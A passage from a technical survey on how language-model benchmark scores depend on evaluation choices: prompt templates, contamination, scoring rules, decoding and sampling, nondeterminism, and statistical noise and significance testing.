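Instruction tuning also changes how much the prompt matters. Aly and colleagues tested T0 with four kinds of template, from no added text to hand-written instructions, and the averages over 12 datasets ranged only from 62.8 to 64.2. Scores on a few datasets, including RTE, still depended strongly on the template.

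Helper models can also bring in prior training. The sentence encoder used to select LM-BFF's solved examples had been trained on SNLI and MNLI. Its full name, roberta-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens, also refers to STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark that is among Gao and colleagues' 15 test tasks. The T5 model that generated their templates had been trained on labelled tasks as well as plain text. They compared it with a version that had not been trained on labelled tasks and found no significant difference in the templates.

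### Benchmark items in the pre-training text

A model's pre-training text can also include web pages or code that contain benchmark items, even if no one deliberately trained the model on them. This contamination can raise accuracy without making the model better at the task, and readers usually can't check for it because most developers don't publish their training text.

One common precaution is to compare the date a model's training data ends with the date the test data came out. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested six models on writing Python functions. They chose only models whose training data ended before February 2024, when the benchmark's source dataset came out. Some of the training dates were hard to establish. The date for Qwen came from a developer's comment on GitHub, and the date for a Mistral model came from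 community discussions and blogs.

Even correct dates would not have been enough, because the benchmark's functions come from public GitHub projects and a model could have learned from the original code before anyone turned it into a test. Rudyk and colleagues say they can't rule this out completely.

Comparing dates can't show whether current models were trained on the labelled development sets of MNLI, RTE and CB, because those sets have been public since 2019 at the latest, years before the models' training data ends. Testing on newly written items, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, is more informative.

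### Models that change or disappear

Researchers can download ALBERT or RoBERTa and run the same weights years later, but the company that owns a proprietary model decides who can use it and for how long. Samuel wanted to include GPT-3 in his test of long inputs, but the original version was no longer accessible, so he used OPT instead. For the other tasks, he had to rely on GPT-3's published scores. A new method can still be compared with those scores, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the original GPT-3 on the new method's prompts or examples.

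Companies often release several models under one product name, so a precise version name helps, but only if it is correct. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gives dated names for the three OpenAI models he tested. The GPT-5 name is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released that model to the public, so a reader can't tell from the name which model produced the scores.

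### Whether newer models gain less from prompting

If a prompting technique helps newer models less, a gain measured on an older model will overstate what the technique adds today. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from programming and arithmetic, not inference tasks.

Rudyk and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of three families, using a plain prompt and four more elaborate ones that included solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o gained less from the elaborate prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and sometimes did worse with them than with the plain prompt. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from solved examples, and the results for Mistral were mixed.

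Of the three pairs, the Qwen models best isolate the effect of a newer version because both have seven billion parameters, and the gains persisted only in that pair. The older Mistral model also has seven billion, but the newer one has 123 billion, so size and version change together. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

Khan found a reversal with a prompt that imposed strict rules, such as using only the numbers given in the problem. On 100 school-level word problems, GPT-4o solved 97 with the rules and 93 with a simple request to think step by step. One problem involved buying 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests would not come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absences twice and got the cost wrong. The rules prevented this error.

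With the model that Khan calls GPT-5, the rules lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 94.0% on 1,317 problems, or 31 fewer correct answers. He attributes this to the model reading the problems too literally. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence because it rests on four problems and he ran each prompt only once.

The prompt can also change which model looks better. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with standard prompts, larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers reversed the order.

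Methods also have less room to show an advantage on the older benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B already scores 91.3% on RTE without examples, so no prompting method could add more than 8.7 points. With ALBERT, PET beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18.9 points on the same benchmark.

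## How the model's output becomes an answer: label scoring, greedy decoding and sampling

Researchers can keep the benchmark, examples, prompt and backbone fixed and still get different accuracies, because they also choose how to turn the model's output into an answer. They can use label scoring, as in the Reeve example, or let the model write freely. If it writes freely, they can take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random (sampling), and they can generate one answer per item or many.

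### Scoring the candidate answers

Label scoring, also called rank classification, picks the possible answer that the model finds most probable. If *x* is the prompt and the answer *y* consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, a left-to-right model gives the answer the probability

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

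score(*y*) = (1/*n*) × log P(*y* | *x*).

Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.2. The one-token answer has the higher raw probability (0.2 versus 0.09), but the two-token answer has the higher average probability per token (0.3 versus 0.2).

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues compared per-token likelihoods on most multiple-choice tasks. On three question-answering benchmarks (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) they used another rule:

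score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | "Answer:").

The denominator is the probability of the answer after a cue with no question, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. Brown and colleagues used this rule on those three benchmarks because it raised accuracy on the development sets, so the scoring rule is one more setting that researchers can tune.

In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues replaced "Answer:" with a short cue suited to each task, such as "because" for questions about causes. They compared the three rules on the largest GPT-3 model, with no examples in the prompt.

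| Task | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by context-free probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CB | 48.2 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.3 |

Each rule scores best on at least one task. Division was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tested with this model, but on HellaSwag it scored almost 24 points lower than per-token averaging.

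On CB and RTE, the first two columns are identical because every verbalizer word is a single token. Dividing by the context-free probability added 8.3 points on RTE, or 23 of the 277 items. Division can also change which model scores higher. On RTE, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat the 13-billion version by 55.2% to 52.7% with raw probabilities, but lost by 48.7% to 54.9% with division.

### Why the most probable answer can be the wrong one

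Holtzman and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't an option. This leaves little probability for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option made of more common words can score higher. Dividing by the context-free probability compensates for how rare the phrase is.

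To test whether synonyms take probability away from an answer, "Surface Form Competition" reversed COPA's questions. It scored the same event after each possible cause, instead of scoring the two causes after the event. The scored text is then identical for both options, so synonyms can't take probability from only one of them. In one question, the log-probability of the answer "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less probable. After the reversal, the event's score was nearly identical for the two causes.

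The overall results are less clear. If competition were the main problem with raw probabilities, removing it should raise accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed questions may read less naturally, which would hide some of the gain.

### Calibration

The "N/A" correction of Zhao and colleagues, which they call calibration, is a similar division, but it keeps the solved examples in the prompt:

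score(*y*) = P(*y* | examples, test item) / P(*y* | examples, "N/A").

It therefore corrects for biases that the examples introduce as well as for the model's general tendency to predict common words. That tendency can be strong. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally frequent, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Calibration can reverse a comparison if only one side uses it. On AG News, a topic-sorting task, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters reached 63.2% with calibration, while the 175-billion-parameter version reached 43.9% without it. With calibration, the larger model scored 73.9%.

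The method made little difference to the largest GPT-3's accuracy on RTE, which stayed the same with no examples, rose by 1.7 points with four and fell by 0.7 points with eight. *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests a possible reason. In a task that compares two texts, "N/A" replaces both, and the model may treat the second "N/A" as following from the first. The supposedly neutral input would then push the correction in the wrong direction.

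The choice of neutral input matters elsewhere too. On SST-2 with one example in the prompt, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% when the neutral input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". Their main results average over three inputs. A paper that reports "calibrated" accuracy without naming the neutral input leaves out a choice that changed accuracy by about ten points on this task.

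### Answers that fill several gaps

When an answer has several tokens, a researcher using a gap-filling model also has to choose the order in which to fill the gaps. Schick and Schütze had to make this choice for PET, which originally allowed only one-token answers. In their example, the vocabulary splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble". They leave two gaps, compute the probability of each piece in its place, and fill in the more probable one. They then compute the probability of the other piece with that piece in place, and multiply the two probabilities.

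They compared this order with two others, using ALBERT after training and leaving out the final classifier.

| Order of filling the gaps | COPA | WSC | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 90.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| Left to right | 89.0 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| All at once | 77.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

COPA's development set has 100 questions, so the first two rows differ by one question. Filling all the gaps at once lowers COPA accuracy by 13 points, because the model scores each token independently of the others and COPA's answers are whole clauses. ALBERT scored 72.5% on COPA before any training, so filling the gaps this way loses most of the gain from its 32 training examples. On WSC the order hardly matters, since most answers have only one or two tokens.

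Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Filling several gaps per step is faster but can lower accuracy. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, tested such methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. One fast method, Fast-dLLM, scored 2.3 points below one-at-a-time filling with one prompt template and 0.8 points above it with another. They also found that published GSM8K accuracies for LLaDA-8B-Instruct differ by up to nine points between studies that used the same decoding method and generation settings.

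### Letting the model write

The alternative to label scoring is to let the model generate text and extract the answer with a parser, usually a short program that looks for a fixed phrase or format. Some papers use both. Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training*, ranked the labels on SuperGLUE but generated text on Natural-Instructions, a collection of writing tasks. They left WSC and ReCoRD out of their SuperGLUE average because models need special scoring algorithms to do well on them, so the average is not comparable with one over all eight tasks.

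If the answer is one word, label scoring and generation often agree. They differ when the model's most probable next word is not a verbalizer word. If "Sadly" had the highest score in the Reeve example, a model generating freely would start with it, and the answer would depend on the rest of the sentence and whether the parser could interpret it.

Parsing rules also vary between papers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after "The answer is" for arithmetic questions and all the text after that phrase for commonsense questions. Most outputs followed this format because the examples in the prompt did. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, had models list violations of a journal's rules in a structured format and matched each finding to a list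 of known violations. A finding counted if it contained a key phrase of at least 12 characters, or a shorter one together with a supporting keyword. Ozaki ignored the field in which models quoted the journal's rule because its wording produced false matches.

Researchers must also decide what to do with an output that contains no recognizable answer. Suppose a model gets 200 of RTE's 277 items right and 60 wrong, and gives no usable answer on the other 17. Its accuracy is 72.2% if the 17 count as errors, 76.9% if the researcher drops them, and 75.3% on average if a random guess replaces each one. Label scoring avoids the problem because it always returns one of the classes.

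Some answers are missing because of the researcher's mistakes. In Ozaki's study, the limit on the combined length of prompt and answer was at first too low, which left no room for the output and caused the software to discard the beginning of the document while the model was writing. This spoiled nine test conditions, and Ozaki raised the limit. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model failed at the task or ran out of space.

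### Greedy decoding, sampling and voting

A model that writes needs a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, which the researcher can first sharpen or flatten with a temperature *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i*, its probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

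At temperature *T* = 1, sampling uses the probabilities the model computed. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and temperature zero means greedy decoding. Majority voting samples several answers to the same item and keeps the most frequent one.

The same model can score differently under these rules. For example, a model might answer 100 yes/no items with a single word, giving the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 items and 0.4 on the other 30. Greedy decoding gets the 70 right and the other 30 wrong, so it scores 70%. Sampling one answer per item gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 right on average, or 54%.

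With voting, let *q* be the probability that the vote picks the answer the model finds more probable. That answer is correct on 70 items and wrong on 30, so the expected accuracy is

0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *q*.

For a vote of five, *q* is 0.683, the probability of at least three successes in five draws that each succeed with probability 0.6. The vote therefore scores 57.3%.

| How the researcher reads off the answer | Expected accuracy (%) |
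|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 70 |
| One sample per item | 54 |
| Majority of 5 samples | 57 |
| Majority of 25 samples | 64 |
| Majority of 101 samples | 69 |
| Correct if any of 5 samples is correct | 97 |

As the number of samples grows, *q* approaches 1 and accuracy approaches the greedy score. More votes can't raise it above that score, because on the other 30 items they only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

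In the last row, the researcher uses the correct answers to pick the best sample, so the score shows what a model could reach if it chose perfectly among its own answers. Even a coin toss scores 97% by this measure on yes/no items. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the small model Llama-2-7B solved 97.7% of GSM8K this way, with 256 attempts per question. That is higher than GPT-4's ordinary score, but the two numbers measure different abilities.

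### When the model reasons first

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The probability of an answer *a* is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning *r* that could lead to it:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*).

Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning and takes the answer at its end, which may not be the answer with the highest total probability. Suppose the greedy line has a probability of 0.2 and leads to "no", while many less likely lines lead to "yes" and have a total probability of 0.6. If "yes" is the right answer, greedy decoding gets the item wrong every time, one sample gets it right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many samples almost always gets it right.

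Wang and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean sampling several lines of reasoning and voting over their answers. They argue that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones. In their main experiments, they sampled 40 outputs per question, and voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedily decoded reasoning to 74.4%.

| Benchmark | Answer without reasoning | Greedy reasoning | Vote over sampled reasoning |
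|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 |

On RTE, chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy by 5.7 points with greedy decoding and raises it by 1.5 points with voting. Two papers could therefore test it on the same model and items and reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps, if one used greedy decoding and the other used voting. The 1.5-point gain is small, about four items if the scores come from RTE's 277 development examples. The gains from voting on ANLI are larger and appear in all three rounds.

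Smaller models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, scored 23.6% with greedy decoding on AQuA, a set of maths problems. One sample scored 19.7%, a vote of five 24.9% and a vote of ten 25.3%. As in the yes/no example, one sample did worse than greedy decoding, but here the votes did better. Their lead is weak evidence for voting, because the vote of five had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

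Accuracy also depends on how the votes are counted. When Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's GSM8K outputs by the raw probability of its whole text, accuracy was 59.9%. Weighting by length-normalized probability gave 74.1%, almost the same as a plain vote. Raw probabilities of long texts differ enormously, so the most probable output probably decides most votes weighted this way, which would explain why the 59.9% is close to the accuracy of greedy decoding.

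Voting over 40 outputs per question also takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 outputs give most of the gain. A fair comparison should give the other method the same number of attempts, as Wang and colleagues did for several alternatives. One was beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable finished one. With ten beams, UL2 scored 16.1% on AQuA, worse than with greedy decoding. Brown and colleagues used beam search with four beams for GPT-3's free-form answers, so "generation" in their paper doesn't mean greedy decoding.

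### Greedy and sampled scores in practice

Song and colleagues measured how much greedy and sampled scores differ for the same models. They sampled at temperature 1 and averaged the scores over 128 runs on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and over 32 runs on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled |
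|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 47.8 | 50.7 |

On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B is slightly ahead of Yi-1.5-9B with greedy decoding but nine points behind with sampling. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowers Qwen's score by 11.5 points and Yi's by 1.9, so no fixed adjustment can convert one kind of score into the other.

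Multiple-choice scores change much less. All the models in the table stay within three points on MMLU-Redux, which Song and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers. An earlier study they cite found that no temperature between 0 and 1 had a statistically significant effect on multiple-choice questions. Old classification benchmarks such as RTE probably behave more like MMLU-Redux than HumanEval, at least when the model answers without reasoning at length.

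Scores also vary between sampled runs. Across 128 runs on GSM8K, Qwen2-7B's best and worst scores were 11.3 points apart, and on HumanEval the gap was 27.4 points. A paper that samples once per item could report any of these scores.

In one GSM8K problem, a boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and his parents object if the cost per class he attends goes above $10. He wants to know how many classes he can miss. Qwen2-7B's greedy output gave the right answer, 4, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. Song and colleagues print four of the wrong samples, and each gives a different answer. When wrong answers vary like this, the right answer can win a vote with far less than half of the samples, which can't happen on a yes/no item.

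Even greedy scores need checking, because they can differ within one paper. Song and colleagues report greedy accuracies for Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Redux of 64.4% in one table and 61.0% in another, with the same sampled average of 61.7% in both. Greedy decoding is 2.7 points above the sampled average in the first table and 0.7 below it in the second.

### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the output

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

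The order of the additions depends on how many requests a server handles together. Servers group different users' requests into batches, and the batch size changes with the load, so a researcher who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the usual computations for running a language model don't depend on the order in which a chip's parallel units finish their work. Many engineers had blamed the differences on that order. In the lab's test, a graphics chip repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result each time. The result changed when the batch size changed.

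A tiny change in probability affects a greedy output only when two tokens are nearly tied. With label scoring, such a change can flip only the few items on which two classes have almost equal scores. A long chain of reasoning contains many more tokens, and one changed token near the start can lead to a different argument and a different answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or version of GPUs can alter greedy outputs, and that reasoning models are affected most.

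Rounding also affects sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it changes token probabilities negligibly when they are close to 0 or 1 and significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. The size of the effect was similar across models, so the paper attributes differences between models' benchmark scores mostly to other causes.

Different wording changes the score more often on some tasks than on others. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks at settings that should have given identical outputs, and measured agreement on both the raw text and the parsed answers. Agreement on parsed answers can't be lower than agreement on raw text, because identical texts give identical answers and different texts can still give the same one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that checking whether answers match is trivial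 on multiple-choice benchmarks because each answer is a single letter.

Running a model locally removes the effect of other users. Ozaki ran open-weight models at temperature zero on a single workstation and repeated 15 test conditions with three random seeds. Twelve conditions gave the same score with every seed, and the other three varied by one detected violation. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy differed between types of graphics chip, but that higher numerical precision made the results on two types nearly identical.

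Researchers can also remove the dependence on batch size with software, but only if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab released versions of the core computations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on that work in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

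### Models whose settings users can't change

Some commercial reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. Researchers can't use greedy decoding with these models, so every score they report for them comes from sampled answers. They often can't use label scoring either, because it needs token probabilities, which the provider may not share. Scoring an answer straight after the question would also skip the reasoning that the model relies on.

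Comparing one of these models with an open model run greedily means using a different decoding rule for each. In the yes/no example, the same model would score 54% under one rule and 70% under the other. For a model that reasons first, either rule could give the higher score. Researchers can sample the open model too, at a temperature they report, and average both models' scores over several runs, with more runs needed to detect a smaller gap.

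## How much a score moves by chance

Every accuracy score depends partly on chance. A benchmark has a limited number of items, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different score. The score also varies with chance in the steps that produce the answers, such as the draw of labelled examples, the training seed and any sampling of tokens.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise and adds them as variances:

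total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Repeating an experiment on the same questions reveals only the prediction noise. Suppose two models answer 100 true/false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If both models always give the same answers, every repeat produces the same two-point lead. But a different 100 questions would typically shift each score by about five points, so the lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

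### The finite test set

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score. For an accuracy of 70% on RTE's 277 development items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277), or 2.75 points, so the interval is ±5.4 points.

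| Items scored | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval | Value of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB, development | 56 | 85% | ±9.4 | 1.8 |
| CB, test | 250 | 85% | ±4.4 | 0.4 |
| RTE, development | 277 | 70% | ±5.4 | 0.36 |
| RTE, test | 3,000 | 70% | ±1.6 | 0.03 |
| MNLI, matched development | 9,815 | 70% | ±0.9 | 0.01 |

The interval around a score of 70% on RTE runs from about 65% to 75%, which includes the published scores of GPT-3, PET and both versions of LM-BFF.

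The formula relies on the normal distribution, which is a rough fit for a set as small as CB's. A system that gets 52 of the 56 items right scores 92.9%, and the formula gives an interval from 86.1% to 99.6%. Wilson's interval, which handles small sets and extreme scores better, runs from 83.0% to 97.2%. With 55 items right, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%.

The ±0.9 margin also assumes that the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct for items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. MNLI's items are also grouped, because a worker wrote three hypotheses for each premise, so ±0.9 may be slightly too narrow.

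Whether a score needs this interval depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own items (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). The choice of items adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

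### Training draws, seeds and decoding

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-large on RTE's full training set 625 times with identical settings, combining 25 random starting points for the new output layer with 25 orders of the training examples. Accuracy on the 277 development items had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The best run reached 77.3%, while two earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model and setup.

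The output layer is a tiny part of the model, but its starting values affected the score about as much as the order of the examples did. Fixing either one still left a standard deviation of 6.6 or 6.7 points. Some runs failed to learn and scored about the same as always giving the more common answer. On SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new layer, but the order of the examples is still random, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. In *MEAL*, Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022) trained ALBERT on five sets of 32 RTE examples, with 20 seeds for each set. Accuracy differed by up to 23.5 points between seeds with the same training set, and by up to 13.7 points between training sets.

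A researcher without development labels can't easily spot a bad run. Köksal and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their random seed. One reached 71.5% and the other 58.5%, although both fitted their training examples almost perfectly.

The spread also depends on how the method uses its templates. On RTE, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.9 points for PET's usual ensemble, which has a separate model for each template, and 4.9 points for a single model trained on all four templates. Averaging the predictions of five such single models reduced the standard deviation to 2.9 points and raised mean accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4%.

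More test items would not remove this kind of noise, because a bad training run lowers accuracy on many items at once. Sampling tokens, by contrast, adds noise to each item separately, and the formula *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* already includes that noise when a model answers each item once.

Researchers can reduce sampling noise by collecting several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

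Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the variance of a single answer's score in Miller's true/false example. At temperature 1, that variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature zero, it is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the questions, so averaging repeated answers can't reduce it. When the model gives its answer in one token, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct token, which removes the variance from sampling.

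Whether the choice of test items or the random seed adds more noise depends on the experiment. In *Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly ask* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, a researcher recalls a study of machine-learning benchmarks in which the choice of test items was the main source of variation. The two are closer in size for few-shot fine-tuning on RTE, where the standard error from the 277 items is about 2.8 points and Köksal and colleagues found a standard deviation across seeds of 1.9 to 4.9 points.

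### What a standard deviation over five draws covers

Gao and colleagues report that LM-BFF with a manual template scores 69.1 on RTE, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five draws. The examples, settings and random seed all changed between draws, so the standard deviation reflects all three.

They don't include the choice of test items, because all five models answered the same 277 questions. They also don't include the template, verbalizer or backbone, which stayed the same.

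The standard deviation, 3.6 points, describes how far one run typically falls from the average. The standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average, is 3.6/√5, or 1.6 points. With only five runs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 69.1 ± 4.5. Both "± 1.6" and "± 3.6" could therefore describe the same five runs. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to state whether they report the standard deviation or the standard error, and which sources of variation it covers.

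Five runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 3.6 is compatible with a true value from about 2.2 to 10.3. LM-BFF's standard deviation was 2.2 with a searched template, which is weak evidence that searching makes the method more stable.

### Reporting the best run

Some papers report the best score from several runs instead of the average. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and the average depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of the scores.

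| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Lead at LM-BFF's RTE spread of 3.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.7 |

Without any change to the method, reporting the best of five runs would raise LM-BFF's expected score with the manual template from 69.1% to about 73.3%, which is above GPT-3's 72.9%.

The table overstates the gain when a few failed runs account for most of the spread, because failed runs increase the standard deviation without raising the best score. The best of 625 normally distributed runs would score about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. With Dodge and colleagues' standard deviation of 6.9 points, that is 21 points, which would put their average run at about 56%. Their average was probably much higher, since two other teams got about 70% with the same setup.

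Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of runs. Their curves were still rising after hundreds of runs, so a "best result" depends on how many runs were done. Testing each model ten times per epoch, instead of only at the end of training, raised the curves further. A method that gets 20 runs and frequent testing therefore has an advantage over one that gets five runs, even if both papers report a "best result".

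### Two methods on the same items

When two methods answer the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Some questions are easy for both methods and others hard for both, and these say nothing about which method is better. A paired test looks only at the items on which the methods disagree. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing classifiers this way. If *b* is the number of items that only method A gets right and *c* the number that only method B gets right, the test computes

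χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good methods would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

If method A gets 200 of RTE's 277 items right and method B gets 190, their accuracies are 72.2% and 68.6%. The result of a paired significance test on that difference depends on how many items both methods get right.

| | Answers mostly agree | Answers often differ |
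|---|---|---|
| Both right | 185 | 160 |
| Only A right | 15 | 40 |
| Only B right | 5 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 72 | 47 |
| χ² | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.5 to 6.7 points | −2.3 to 9.5 points |

The lead is significant in the first column but not in the second. An unpaired comparison, which assumes the two scores came from different items, gives an interval of about −4.0 to 11.2 points for both columns.

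Published tables rarely allow a paired test because they give only the accuracies. Here the accuracies give *b* − *c* = 10, where *b* and *c* count the items that only one of the two methods gets right. But *b* + *c* could be anything from 10 to 164, so χ² could be anywhere from 10 down to 0.6. To run the test, a reader needs both methods' predictions for each item, or at least *b* and *c*.

Some researchers do publish this information. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) gives the number of questions that each method "broke" or "fixed" compared with a baseline. It applies an exact McNemar's test, corrected for 36 comparisons on each benchmark. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) proposed similar openness for few-shot learning. Every method in their benchmark receives the same 90 draws of examples, and the results for each draw are public so that later researchers can run paired tests.

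A reader can rule out some claims of significance without item-level data. If two methods disagree on five items and one method is right on all five, the exact version of the test gives a *p*-value of 0.0625; with six items, it gives 0.031. A lead must be at least six items to be significant at the 0.05 level. On CB's development set, six items are 10.7 points, so the three-point gap between GPT-3 and PET could not be significant for any pair of single runs.

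Wang offers a rule of thumb for the remaining cases. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's score. By this rule, two single runs near 70% on RTE would need to differ by about 5.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Wang's data come from newer models and benchmarks, so the rule may not fit the few-shot systems of 2020 as well.

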